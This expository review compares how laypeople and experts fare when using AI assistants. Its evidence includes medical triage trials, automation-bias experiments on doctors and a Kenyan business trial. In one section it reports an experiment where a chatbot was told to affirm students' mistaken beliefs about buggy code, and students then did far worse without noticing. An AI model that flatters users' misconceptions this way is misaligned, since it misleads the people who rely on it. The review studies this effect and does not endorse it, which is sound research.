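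This research mostly covered correct advice, where dropping out at any step means missing a benefit, as when a woman ignores a leaflet about folic acid. Dropping out protects people when the advice is wrong. The man with bromism completed every step, but someone with less confidence, money or interest in nutrition might have given up early and stayed well. Resources that help people follow good advice can also help them follow bad advice, unless they notice that it is bad. Better-off users could therefore be more exposed to some errors, and the research on leaflets and taxes doesn't show which effect is larger.

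Unlike a leaflet, an assistant can also explain a word, translate a paragraph, shorten an answer or respond to a follow-up question, all of which make information easier to understand. That should help people with low health literacy most, but it may not close much of the gap. In the folic acid example, suppose an assistant explains the leaflet so well that nobody drops out at the understanding step. The leaflet then works for 66 in 100 better-off women and 41 in 100 others. Both groups gain, but the gap only falls from 26 to 25 percentage points, because the other four steps remain. An assistant that also ordered the supplements and sent reminders would do more.

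Using an assistant well takes some skill, which Qama (2026), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Health Self-Management With Conversational AI*, calls "prompt literacy". It includes asking a question that produces a usable answer and recognising that the answer is not professional medical advice. A leaflet gives everyone the same text, but an assistant may give a detailed plan to someone who describes their illness well and only general tips to someone who does not. Qama suggests teaching these skills to patients and the relatives who care for them, perhaps during rehabilitation. That could narrow the gap, but a course takes a lot of effort, and the people who most need it may be the least likely to finish it.

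### Do assistants narrow or widen gaps in health information?

People argued about who would benefit from online health tools long before chatbots became common. *Web-Based Interventions for Behavior Change and Self-Management* describes both sides. Optimists thought the internet would give patients information that only professionals used to have, and that video and pictures would make it clear to people who read poorly. They thought it could also bring services to remote places, as online therapy did for people in rural Australia who lived far from a trained therapist. Others thought that people with good internet access and skills would benefit and everyone else would fall further behind.

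Assistants strengthen the hopeful case in some ways. Barnhart cites OpenAI figures showing that more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about health. Seven in ten of these conversations take place outside clinic hours, when a doctor is hard to reach even for people who have one. For someone without a doctor, the alternative may be a web search or a guess, so an assistant that makes some mistakes could still be a large improvement.

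Language also affects who benefits. *Health information for all* (Fitton, 2024) summarizes an article in the BMJ, a medical journal. According to that article, language models could widen access to health information, but most did badly in languages with little digital text. When asked in Vietnamese about the symptoms of atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, GPT-3.5 described Parkinson's disease. That model is long out of date, so the example is a poor guide to current assistants. The underlying problem is a difference in the quality of answers across languages rather than a difference in risk.

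Barnhart's objection would still apply if every answer were equally good, because people without a regular doctor would have no doctor who might catch a mistake. Cheap advice from a chatbot might also make politicians less willing to fund clinics, leaving some patients with doctors who use AI and others with only the AI. A correct answer can also do harm. A patient who cannot afford their medicine might ask what happens if they miss a dose, learn correctly that one missed dose is usually not serious, and start skipping doses to save money.

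Barnhart separates documented problems from predicted ones, and most of the harms specific to ChatGPT Health are predictions. For example, there is good evidence that some Americans ration medicines because of cost, but not that assistants have made this more common. The evidence of benefit is also limited. Hayre and colleagues found encouraging results for digital blood pressure programmes in underserved communities, with the largest improvements when an app came with help from a health professional. This shows that digital tools can work for disadvantaged people, but not that they narrowed the gap between those people and everyone else. An assistant used alone also lacks the professional's help.

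The two sides are also partly arguing about different gaps, one in information and the other in uncaught errors. Someone who has never been able to see a doctor may gain far more information from an assistant than someone who sees a doctor regularly, but may also act on more of its mistakes. That would narrow the gap in information and widen the gap in errors. To find out whether that person is better off overall, researchers would have to compare their health with what it would have been without the assistant, and usage figures do not provide that comparison.

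## Randomised trials with members of the public

In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign some people to use an assistant and others to use something else. The groups should then be similar in education, health and income, so a clear difference in their results probably comes from the assistant.

### The Oxford medical trial

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, Nature Medicine, February 2026) describes a randomised trial with members of the public. Three doctors wrote ten cases that a person might face at home, including a common cold, gallstones, pneumonia and a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. The doctors revised each case until they agreed on the right level of care, choosing from five options between self-care and calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers,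 listed the conditions that might explain each case. The cases contained irrelevant details, so participants had to work out what mattered.

The researchers recruited 1,298 UK adults online and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The fourth, the control group, used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a website they trusted, most often that of the National Health Service (NHS). Participants then chose a level of care and named the conditions they had in mind. Their answer about conditions counted as right if at least one condition they named was on the doctors' list. Each group gave 600 responses.

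The researchers also gave the full text of each case directly to the models, with no participant involved.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
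| Participant picks the right level of care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using them did so about a third of the time. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high as the chatbot users', which would mean a success rate of about 47% if exactly a third of chatbot users succeeded. The control group was also better at naming the most serious conditions.

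The choice of care matters more for safety, because it decides whether someone with a bleed around the brain goes to hospital. The chatbots made no significant difference to this choice. About 43% of all responses were right, compared with 20% for random guessing, and every group tended to underestimate how urgent the case was. The trial shows that these chatbots failed to help, but not that they led people to choose worse care.

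The models were also much worse at choosing the right level of care than at naming conditions. Alone, they chose correctly in only 56.3% of cases, so someone who followed their advice perfectly would still have been wrong more than four times in ten. The control group also had a good alternative in the NHS website, and the same chatbots might have compared better in a country without a similar public health site.

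### Where the right answers were lost

The models alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. They mentioned one in about 69% of conversations with participants, but no more than 35% of participants included one in their final answer.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information the model needed, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. One participant given the gallstones case did not say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all of which could have pointed to gallstones.

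Two participants with the brain bleed case sent GPT-4o very similar messages about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. Only one of them added that the headache had come on suddenly. That person got the correct advice to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room. A doctor using the model would probably have known to mention the sudden start. But a doctor who received the message without that detail would probably have asked how the headache began, and the model could have done the same.

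The models made other mistakes that had little to do with the user. In two conversations, a model began with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones after the participant gave more details. In two others, a model focused mainly on a minor term, such as "Saudi Arabia". One reply recommended calling part of a US phone number and the Australian emergency number.

The earlier example of the expert and the novice left out the benefit of describing a problem well. The drop from 95 to 69 gives only a rough idea of how large that benefit could be, because the researchers asked the models directly for relevant conditions, while some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause.

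The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were right. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were right, so they chose only slightly better than someone picking from the model's suggestions at random. In around half or more of the conversations where the model mentioned a relevant condition, the participant did not end up naming one.

Some participants chose for poor reasons. One explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident", which is weak evidence that an answer is right, since training can reward confident guessing. But another held back a symptom to test the model's suggestions with later, and a third, whose case was kidney stone pain, noticed that the model had misread the symptoms and steered it to the right conclusion. People without medical training can catch some errors, but the 30 conversations are too few to show how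 often.

Part of the loss may also come from the scoring. An answer counted as right if it included one correct condition, so a model that listed several had more chances to be right than a participant who listed one.

Participants who used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models to friends or family for medical purposes, even though they chose care no more accurately and named fewer relevant conditions. They received no feedback on their answers, and neither do many people who ask a chatbot about real symptoms at home.

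### What the trial says about knowledge

The trial had no group of doctors or nurses using the same chatbots, so it cannot show how much better an expert would have done. Before the task, participants reported their education, medical expertise, fluency in English, internet habits and experience with language models. Bean and colleagues tested whether these affected the results, but they put the tests in supplementary tables and drew no conclusion in the article about which participants did better, including whether medical knowledge or experience with chatbots helped.

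The researchers have published their data, so others can look for such differences. However, they chose each group to resemble the UK population, so few participants are likely to have had medical training. People with more education may also differ in reading speed, patience or health, and random assignment to a chatbot does not separate the effects of these traits from the effect of knowledge.

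### Why simulated patients missed the problem

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so developers often test medical chatbots on exam questions or on simulated patients, which are language models playing the patient. Bean and colleagues checked whether either method would have predicted their results.

The researchers first gave the models 236 medical licensing exam questions about the conditions in the trial's cases. The models usually passed. In several instances, a model scored more than 80% on the questions about a condition, while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the matching case right.

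The researchers then replaced the participants with GPT-4o. They told it to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, gave it a case and had it consult each of the three chatbots, for a total of 300 conversations. These simulated patients picked the right level of care 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, much more often than the real participants did. They also varied far less. For 26 of the 30 combinations of chatbot and case, all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one.

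The simulation was too optimistic, and it also barely showed which cases cause trouble. For the level of care, real people scored only 2 to 3 percentage points higher on cases where simulated patients scored 10 points higher, and these estimates were uncertain. For naming conditions, the simulated and real scores were unrelated.

The likely reason is that a model instructed to be ignorant still writes as if it knew which symptoms matter. This is a particular problem for studies of how safety depends on expertise, because if simulated novices describe their symptoms better than real novices do, tests that use them will make an assistant look safer for novices than it is.

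### Other tools and newer models

All three models in the Oxford trial were available in 2024, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical tests, but say it is unclear whether the people who use them will do better too. The studies below only partly answer this, because each differs from the Oxford trial in more than the age of the model.

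Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, tested how advice affects people's judgements when they do not have to describe the problem themselves. They gave 600 people in Germany who were not medical professionals a real patient's written description of symptoms. Participants judged whether the case needed emergency care, a doctor's appointment or only self-care, then judged again after seeing prepared advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-checking app.

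Participants' accuracy rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with Ada's advice but stayed about the same with ChatGPT's, at 54.8% before and 54.2% after. The answers date from March 2024, so they can't be used to judge newer versions of ChatGPT. The Ada result does show that people without medical training can benefit from good advice. Ada had solved 19 of the 27 cases (about 70%) in an earlier test, so participants got roughly two-thirds of the improvement they could have had by following its advice every time.

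Interviews with 24 other people suggest why advice sometimes fails to help. Some felt overwhelmed by the amount of information, and some accepted a recommendation because it matched what they already believed. How well this works depends on whether those beliefs are correct. When recommendations contradicted each other, people became more inclined to see a doctor, which is safer but can lead to unnecessary visits.

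The chatbots may also have had little to add. Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel (2025), in *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, reviewed 19 studies of people or tools deciding what care a case needs. Language models alone were right between 57.8% and 76.0% of the time, depending on the study, and laypeople alone between 47.3% and 62.4%. The ranges overlap, so in some settings even perfect use of a model would have brought only a small gain.

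A much larger trial ran in China from April to July 2025. It enrolled 6,360 people and compared AI with ordinary internet search, according to the registry entry for Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*. The AI was DeepSeek, a Chinese model, according to Veeva's listing of the same trial, *the diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language model collaboration*. Researchers also planned to compare participants' decisions with those of doctors and of the model alone. That comparison could show how close a chatbot brings laypeople to doctors' accuracy, but not whether doctors would gain more from the same chatbot.

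The most encouraging result comes from people with some training. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, researchers randomly assigned 68 medical students to diagnose cases with or without a language model. Students with the model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without it. In one case, a rare blood vessel disease, 85.3% of students with the model and none of those without it got the diagnosis right.

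These students may have benefited more than the Oxford participants because their medical knowledge helped them decide what to tell the model and which suggestions to take seriously. But they also had different cases, involving rare diseases, which leave more room for a model to help than common ones do. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give students and laypeople the same cases and the same model.

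The assistant can also be the one asking the questions. In a 2026 study at a clinic in Boston, 98 real patients talked to a Google chatbot up to five days before seeing their doctor. In more than half of cases, the chatbot's suggestions included the diagnosis that doctors later confirmed, according to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*. Doctors watched every conversation and never had to stop one for the safety reasons set in advance, though they corrected or added to as many as six, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026).

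An assistant that takes a medical history could reduce the harm from partial descriptions, because patients would no longer need to know which symptoms matter. The Boston study, which Google's parent company funded, had no comparison group, so it doesn't show how much this helps. It also removed the main risk in question here, that only the patient is left to catch a mistake, because a doctor watched the conversation and another appointment was already booked.

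Newer products can still give poor advice, even when no user is involved to misunderstand it. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a test in which Ramaswamy and colleagues gave ChatGPT Health written cases, with no human users. ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of clear emergencies, and care that was too urgent in 64.8% of cases that people could safely manage at home. These errors matter because, in KFF's 2026 poll, 41% of those who used AI for health said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a professional.

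*CARE-Bench* also gives an example of an accurate reply that is hard to act on. Asked about dizziness, a model recommended rest and monitoring, listed signs that would call for urgent care and asked for more information, all in one answer. A nurse could work out which part applied, but a dizzy person with no training might not. This difficulty may be one reason why participants in the Oxford trial made poor use of correct suggestions.

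### When the assistant agrees with a mistake

Participants in the medical trials mostly started without a firm view. But people often bring their own theory, and an assistant that agrees with it can leave them worse off. *Invisible Saboteurs*, the experiment with novice programmers, measured this effect in detail.

The researchers recruited 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning. Each student had to fix two programs, each with four planted errors. They used a highly sycophantic chatbot for one program and a less sycophantic one for the other, and the order varied between students. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1. Before each reply, a separate model that had access to the solutions identified what the student had misunderstood and passed this to the chatbot. The highly sycophantic chatbot had instructions to support the student's beliefs anyway, while the other had no such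 instructions and tended to correct them.

The researchers scored each repaired program on a scale where 0% meant no better than the faulty version and 100% meant as good as a version with every error fixed. Students averaged 49% with the less sycophantic chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one. Results varied widely between students, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

Students asked both chatbots about the same number of questions based on a misconception, and relied on both to a similar degree. But with the sycophantic chatbot, they spent 47.4% of their working time following unhelpful advice, compared with 3% with the other. One student kept trying to repair irrelevant code that the sycophantic chatbot had written to fit a mistaken theory, and said afterwards, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot".

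The researchers also asked students before and after each task how confident they were in 12 statements about the program. The less sycophantic chatbot made students less confident in their mistaken beliefs, but the sycophantic one did not. Sycophancy made no significant difference to how many statements students judged correctly. Corrections did not always work, and one student dismissed accurate advice that contradicted their theory, then rated the chatbot as unreliable for giving it.

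Afterwards, 17 of the 24 students (71%) described no difference related to sycophancy. Twelve of them saw no difference at all, and the other five had noticed something else, such as the formatting or the tone. The paper sometimes presents this result as 71% noticing no difference at all. Several students blamed themselves for the sycophantic chatbot's poor help, saying they had asked uninformed questions.

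All the students were novices, so the experiment can't show whether experts would have been more likely to notice the sycophancy. Students who did better on a short knowledge test did not end up with significantly more accurate beliefs, and familiarity with the subject did not predict who noticed the sycophancy. Sycophancy lowered the accuracy of students' beliefs by about 22 points on a scale from −100 to 100, but frequent use of chatbots seemed to offset about 17 of those points.

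This is weak evidence that AI literacy may protect people from sycophancy better than a little extra domain expertise does. The 24 students all came from one university and differed too little in knowledge for a fair test of expertise, and people who use assistants often don't necessarily understand how they fail. The experiment also made sycophancy more harmful than it would usually be. The researchers encouraged students to begin with their own theories, which gave the chatbot more mistakes to agree with, and the corrective chatbot had help that an ordinary assistant lacks.

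### Errors that people can see

The students did not see that the sycophantic chatbot was failing them, so they did not cut back on it. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues found that people did use an AI tool less when they saw it make more errors. They asked 577 people to work on diagrams with the tool, made it fail 10%, 30% or 50% of the time on either easier or harder diagrams, and measured how much people went on using it.

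Errors on easy diagrams did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones. The researchers had expected easy errors to put people off more, because a person who fails at something simple will probably fail at something difficult too. The participants' reaction may be sensible, since AI can fail at tasks that people find easy and succeed at tasks they find hard. It could also mean that people miss a useful warning when errors on easy tasks do predict errors on hard ones.

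People can adjust only to errors they notice, and most people would notice a missing arrow in a diagram but not a missing diagnosis. If experts see more of an assistant's errors in their own field, they should also learn sooner when to stop using it. Anthis and colleagues did not test this, and experts who used the assistant less would also lose some correct answers.

### What trials without experts can show

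A trial of laypeople can show whether an assistant helps them, and at what point they lose the benefit. It cannot show that expertise would have prevented the loss. For that, researchers need experts and laypeople, each with and without the assistant, and the comparison is:

Extra benefit to experts = (experts with − experts without) − (laypeople with − laypeople without)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that doctors choose the right care in 80% of cases without a chatbot and 82% with it, while laypeople choose correctly in 43% of cases either way. With the chatbot, doctors are 39 percentage points more accurate than laypeople. But the gap is already 37 points without it, so only 2 points come from doctors using the chatbot better. A study that compared the two groups only while they used the chatbot would greatly overstate how much its value depends on expertise.

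Average accuracy can hide how well each group catches errors, so researchers also need to record which of the assistant's answers were wrong and what people did with them. The Oxford researchers did part of this by tracking which conditions the models suggested.

Trials of laypeople can also test whether a tool works for them, as Ada did in Germany. A developer who wants a safer assistant may need to know this more urgently than the size of the gap between laypeople and experts.

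These trials are less useful when they measure participants' own opinions of the answers. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten laypeople and five physicians rated chatbot replies to questions like those a patient might ask. The physicians' ratings clearly separated the better chatbots from the weaker ones, but the laypeople rated them all about equally well.

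## Experiments that compare experts with novices

The most direct way to measure what expertise adds is to give experts and novices the same task, with and without the same AI. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *AI Knows Best?* with 47 trained tutors and 48 non-tutors recruited online.

### Tutors and novices

Participants read what a tutor had said to a student after a maths problem and decided whether it was effective praise. Effective praise links a particular success to the student's effort, so "Good job" is too vague. After a short lesson on this, participants judged five sets of 20 replies, one set without AI and four with a verdict from GPT-4. In three of the four, GPT-4 also explained its verdict in writing, highlighted the relevant words, or did both. The researchers chose the replies so that GPT-4 was right about 16 in every 20.

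Without AI, the tutors were right 69.6% of the time and the novices 71.4%, which is not a significant difference. With AI, the tutors averaged 71.6% and the novices 75.5%. The novices accepted 80% of GPT-4's wrong verdicts, compared with 70% for the tutors, but they rejected only 11% of its right verdicts, compared with 18% for the tutors. The novices did better overall because GPT-4 was right four times as often as it was wrong. If both groups had kept accepting and rejecting verdicts at these rates, the tutors would have done better only with an AI that was right less than about 58% of the time.

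These figures overstate the AI's influence, because people make some of the same mistakes without it. When they saw no verdict, tutors were wrong on 52% of the replies that GPT-4 misjudged, and novices on 54%. Wrong advice raised the error rate by about 18 percentage points for tutors and 26 for novices, while right advice lowered it by about 7 and 12 points. Both kinds of advice affected tutors roughly two-thirds as much as novices, so the tutors seem to have given all the advice less weight rather than picked out the bad advice.

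The tutors were also not very expert. They were 22 years old on average, the novices had just taken the same lesson, and neither group was better at the task without AI. The experiment therefore tests the effect of experience, and perhaps the confidence that comes with it, more than the effect of superior knowledge. The novices gained more from AI (about 4 points, against 2 for the tutors), but the difference could be due to chance.

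Written explanations made people agree with GPT-4 more often, whether it was right or wrong, while highlighting made no clear difference in either case. Neither kind of explanation improved accuracy significantly, although people spent 10 to 13 seconds on each reply instead of 6 or 7. Both groups were less accurate than GPT-4 alone in every version.

### Experience among doctors

Medicine offers a better test, because experienced doctors usually know more than students. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 259 Swedish doctors and medical students looked at 21 photographs of children's eardrums and decided whether each ear was healthy, had fluid behind the eardrum or had an acute infection. They did this once alone and once with suggestions that appeared to come from an AI. The researchers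 had written the suggestions and made three of them wrong.

On those three photographs, the accuracy of doctors with at least 11 years of experience fell from 56% to 36%, and that of students from 35% to 17%. The experienced doctors were still right twice as often as the students, mainly because they started from a higher level. They lost slightly more percentage points than the students but a smaller share of their initial accuracy, just over a third compared with half.

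Unlike the tutors, the experienced doctors did not also reject good advice. When the suggestion was right, their accuracy rose from 71% to 87%, while the students' rose from 69% to 83%. There was therefore no crossover like the one in the earlier model. However, the results for wrong advice come from only three photographs, which may have been unusual.

An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, found a greater benefit from experience. It asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Experience therefore mattered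 mainly when the AI was wrong, though even the most experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of those cases. Because the comparison doesn't include ratings made without suggestions, it is unclear how much of the experts' advantage came from resisting the AI and how much from being better at reading mammograms.

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found a difference in the same direction between trainee radiologists at two levels, using written breast-imaging cases. The more advanced trainees had about one-eleventh the odds of being misled by the AI's risk estimate, but the study included only 20 trainees, so the true difference could be much smaller.

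### When doctors have sources to check

Many chatbots now cite sources, so a doctor can often check those sources as well as compare the chatbot's answer with their own. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested whether sources help. The participants were 46 physicians working in dermatology in 21 countries, most with at least four years of experience after specialist training. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. For each question, the physician first answered alone, then saw an answer from a system called CORA with the guideline or textbook passages it cited. The physician marked whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

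The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. When they were wrong and CORA was right, they switched to the right answer 64.3% of the time. When they were right and CORA was wrong, they gave up their answer 35.4% of the time.

The published counts also imply how accurate the physicians were when CORA was right and when it was wrong. In the 644 of 736 decisions where CORA was right, the physicians' accuracy rose from 73% without CORA to 90% with it. In the other 92, it fell from 52% to 34%. The table compares these figures with those from the two other experiments that measured how accurate people were without AI help.

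| Group | AI right: alone | AI right: with AI | AI wrong: alone | AI wrong: with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices judging praise (Chen and colleagues) | 78% | 89% | 46% | 20% |
| Tutors judging praise (Chen and colleagues) | 75% | 82% | 48% | 30% |
| Medical students, eardrums (Hedman and colleagues) | 69% | 83% | 35% | 17% |
| Doctors with 11 or more years, eardrums (Hedman and colleagues) | 71% | 87% | 56% | 36% |
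| Physicians, dermatology (Chanda and colleagues) | 73% | 90% | 52% | 34% |

The tasks differ, so the rows are not a ranking. Wrong advice made every group less accurate than it had been alone, including experienced doctors working in their own field. The novices judging praise lost 26 points, and every other group lost between 18 and 20. The "alone" columns also show that people found the cases the AI got wrong harder. So experts' knowledge is weakest on some of the same cases where the assistant most needs correcting.

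When CORA was wrong, its citations had a large effect on whether physicians kept their own right answer. They kept it in 23 of 25 cases when none of the cited passages seemed to support CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one did. A passage can be about the right disease or drug without establishing the claim, and the physicians did not reliably notice the difference. Checking the sources, as a careful user should, seems to have led some of them to give up a correct answer.

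The experiment was small, and the physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have judged a passage supportive because the answer had already convinced them. It also had no group that took a second look without CORA. The physicians missed many errors despite their expertise, but because the experiment included no laypeople, it doesn't show how many more a patient would have missed.

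### Doctors who had learned how AI fails

The physicians might have done better if they had known more about language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training in AI literacy. The training covered what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

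The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. The recommendations were free of errors for half the doctors, but the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six for the other half. About 70% of participants in each group chose to look at the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician, a medical digest.

Doctors who received flawed recommendations in three of the six cases scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after adjustment. They named the correct diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%. These averages cover all six cases, so if the errors lowered performance only in the cases that contained them, the drop in those cases was about twice as large.

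The trial shows that doctors make worse diagnoses when the AI's advice is wrong than when it is right, and that 20 hours of AI literacy training on top of a medical degree did not prevent this. The result is sometimes taken as evidence that such training does not work, but the trial cannot show whether it helped, because every doctor received it. The trial also had no group without AI.

### Why results from different tasks are hard to compare

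Liu's stress test and the study by Chanda and colleagues both measured resistance to bad advice as the share of right answers that people keep after seeing a wrong suggestion. This share was 0.666 among Liu's 244 non-experts, who judged art, and 0.851 among Chanda and colleagues' 223 dermatology professionals, who had an average of 15.5 years of experience. The share that the professionals gave up was less than half as large, but the two groups did different tasks, so expertise may not explain the difference.

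But the two groups did different tasks. A wrong suggestion about a painting may be more convincing than one about a skin condition, or the art participants may have cared less about being right. Separating the effect of expertise from that of the task would have required non-experts in the dermatology study or art experts in the art study. Liu therefore treats the difference between the two studies as purely descriptive.

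The dermatology professionals also resisted good advice. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched only 10.0% of the time, compared with 30.6% for the art participants. Suppose that people in both groups start out right half the time, never abandon a right answer that the AI agrees with, and get right advice in 19 cases out of 24, as in both studies. With the AI's advice, the art participants would end up with about 9 more right answers per 100 cases, and the professionals with about 2 more.

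The two dermatology studies show how much the setting matters. Chanda's physicians switched to a right suggestion 64.3% of the time, more than six times as often as Liu's professionals, and resisted wrong ones less often. Both groups worked in the same specialty, but the studies differed in the AI, the questions and whether participants saw sources, so a single figure for how much experts resist bad advice would mean little.

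In another part of the stress test, a study of chess decisions, an AI that had been right 80% of the time became right only 20% of the time after 20 of 30 trials. The share of good final moves fell from 70% to 21% over the next five trials and recovered only to 33% in the last five. The moves people chose before seeing the AI's advice stayed about as good as before, so they still had the skill. They set it aside because they had learned to trust the AI while it was reliable and were slow to stop trusting it.

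### Whether laypeople trust the better answers

Novices could protect themselves without knowing a subject if accurate answers seemed more trustworthy to them. *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, the small study in which laypeople rated all the chatbots about equally well, also compared their ratings with the physicians' for each answer. The answers came from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and responded to 30 questions that people had posted on a medical forum. If lay trust followed accuracy, laypeople should have placed more trust in the answers that physicians rated as more accurate.

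The correlation between the two was 0.03 for ChatGPT, 0.12 for Claude and 0.47 for Gemini, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The link was clear only for Gemini. Lay trust also correlated with how logically consistent the physicians found a reply, at 0.50 for ChatGPT and 0.45 for Gemini, but only 0.11 for Claude. Laypeople may be able to judge whether an answer is consistent, but a consistent answer can still be wrong.

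The ChatGPT replies that physicians rated as more accurate and complete were the ones that laypeople found harder to understand. A novice who prefers the clearest answer could therefore get a less accurate or complete one.

This evidence is weak. The physicians agreed with each other only moderately, so any correlation with their ratings looks smaller than it should. The study calculated 45 such correlations. Eight were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about two. People also do not always act on answers they say they trust.

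### Who gains when people use AI for real work

Much of the advice people want from an assistant has no right answer, unlike laboratory tasks. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, tested what happens when people act on such advice. They randomly assigned 640 small-business owners in Kenya to receive either a GPT-4 assistant on WhatsApp or a standard business guide. The owners ran fast-food stalls, poultry farms, computer shops and other businesses. The assistant answered each question with three to five practical suggestions.

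On average, the assistant had no clear effect on revenue and profit. But owners whose businesses had performed below the median before the trial did about 8% to 10% worse with the assistant than similar owners with the guide. Those whose businesses had performed above it seem to have gained about 15%, although this estimate is less certain. The difference in effect between the two groups is unlikely to be due to chance.

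The researchers' working paper suggested that the gap arose because struggling owners had asked for help with harder problems. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, instead attributes the gap to which suggestions the owners chose to carry out, and finds that neither the questions nor the advice explains it. Similarly, participants in the Oxford medical trial chose among a chatbot's suggestions only slightly better than at random.

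If the published explanation is right, the stronger owners were better at recognising useful advice, a skill close to the one needed to catch an assistant's errors. But business success does not prove expertise. The stronger owners may also have had more savings, better staff or better locations, and so been able to carry out suggestions that poorer owners could not. Previous use of ChatGPT made no detectable difference, so familiarity with AI does not seem to explain the result.

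Other studies of work have found the opposite pattern. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) summarises research on customer support, consulting and coding in which language models saved time or improved quality, and less experienced or weaker workers often gained the most. Otis and colleagues cite experiments with support agents and writers that found improvements of about half a standard deviation, at least three times the largest average effect consistent with their own results in Kenya.

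Ma and colleagues also list studies in which experienced people gained more, and some in which AI made experts worse off. In one, AI slowed experienced software developers by about 20%, although they believed it sped them up by about 20%. The tools are now outdated, but the mistaken belief still matters because it came from experts judging their own work.

### Why the results differ

Part of the conflict arises because average performance and protection against errors are different measures. Suppose an assistant is right 85% of the time. A novice who would be right 50% of the time alone gains 35 percentage points by copying every answer, but catches none of the assistant's mistakes. An expert who is right 90% of the time alone would lose 5 points by copying every answer. Chen's novices showed a milder version of this pattern. They were more accurate than the tutors on average but made more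 errors when the AI was wrong. A workplace study can therefore find that novices gain the most even if the same assistant is riskier for them.

The kind of task also matters. A support agent can send a drafted reply with few changes, so a good draft helps even someone who could not have written it. But a shopkeeper who gets a suggestion to change prices has to decide whether it suits their shop, find the money and carry it out. Much of what the stronger owners already knew may have been how to do these things.

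Deferring to a model works more often when the model is more accurate. Ma and colleagues cite the same study of consultants as evidence both that AI improves the quality of work and that it lowers quality on tasks that are hard for the model. Workers who accept whatever the model produces will look skilled on tasks the model does well and careless on the hard ones. As models improve, they do more tasks well, which should help novices on average but would not make them better at spotting the errors that remain.

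A third difference is how easily a user can check the work. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, and that junior doctors and non-specialists agree with wrong output more often.

Ma and colleagues' own experiment shows how hard checking can be. They gave 20 professionals, from designers to data scientists, 30 minutes and an AI agent to build a program that predicts which employees will leave a company. The instructions pointed out that the data did not record who had left, so participants had to construct a substitute. Without intervention, the agent constructed a circular one. For example, it might label everyone who attends few meetings as likely to leave, then use meeting attendance to "predict" who will leave. The program then scores about 90% or more without having learned anything about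 resignations.

Of the 15 participants who submitted a working prediction model, 11 made this mistake. Experts more often broke the task into parts, questioned assumptions and steered the agent, while novices more often handed over the important decisions and struggled to judge the result. Participants who delegated more completed more of the task but were also more likely to submit something invalid, so comparing only completion would have made delegating look like the best approach. The experiment suggests these patterns, but 20 participants are too few to establish them.

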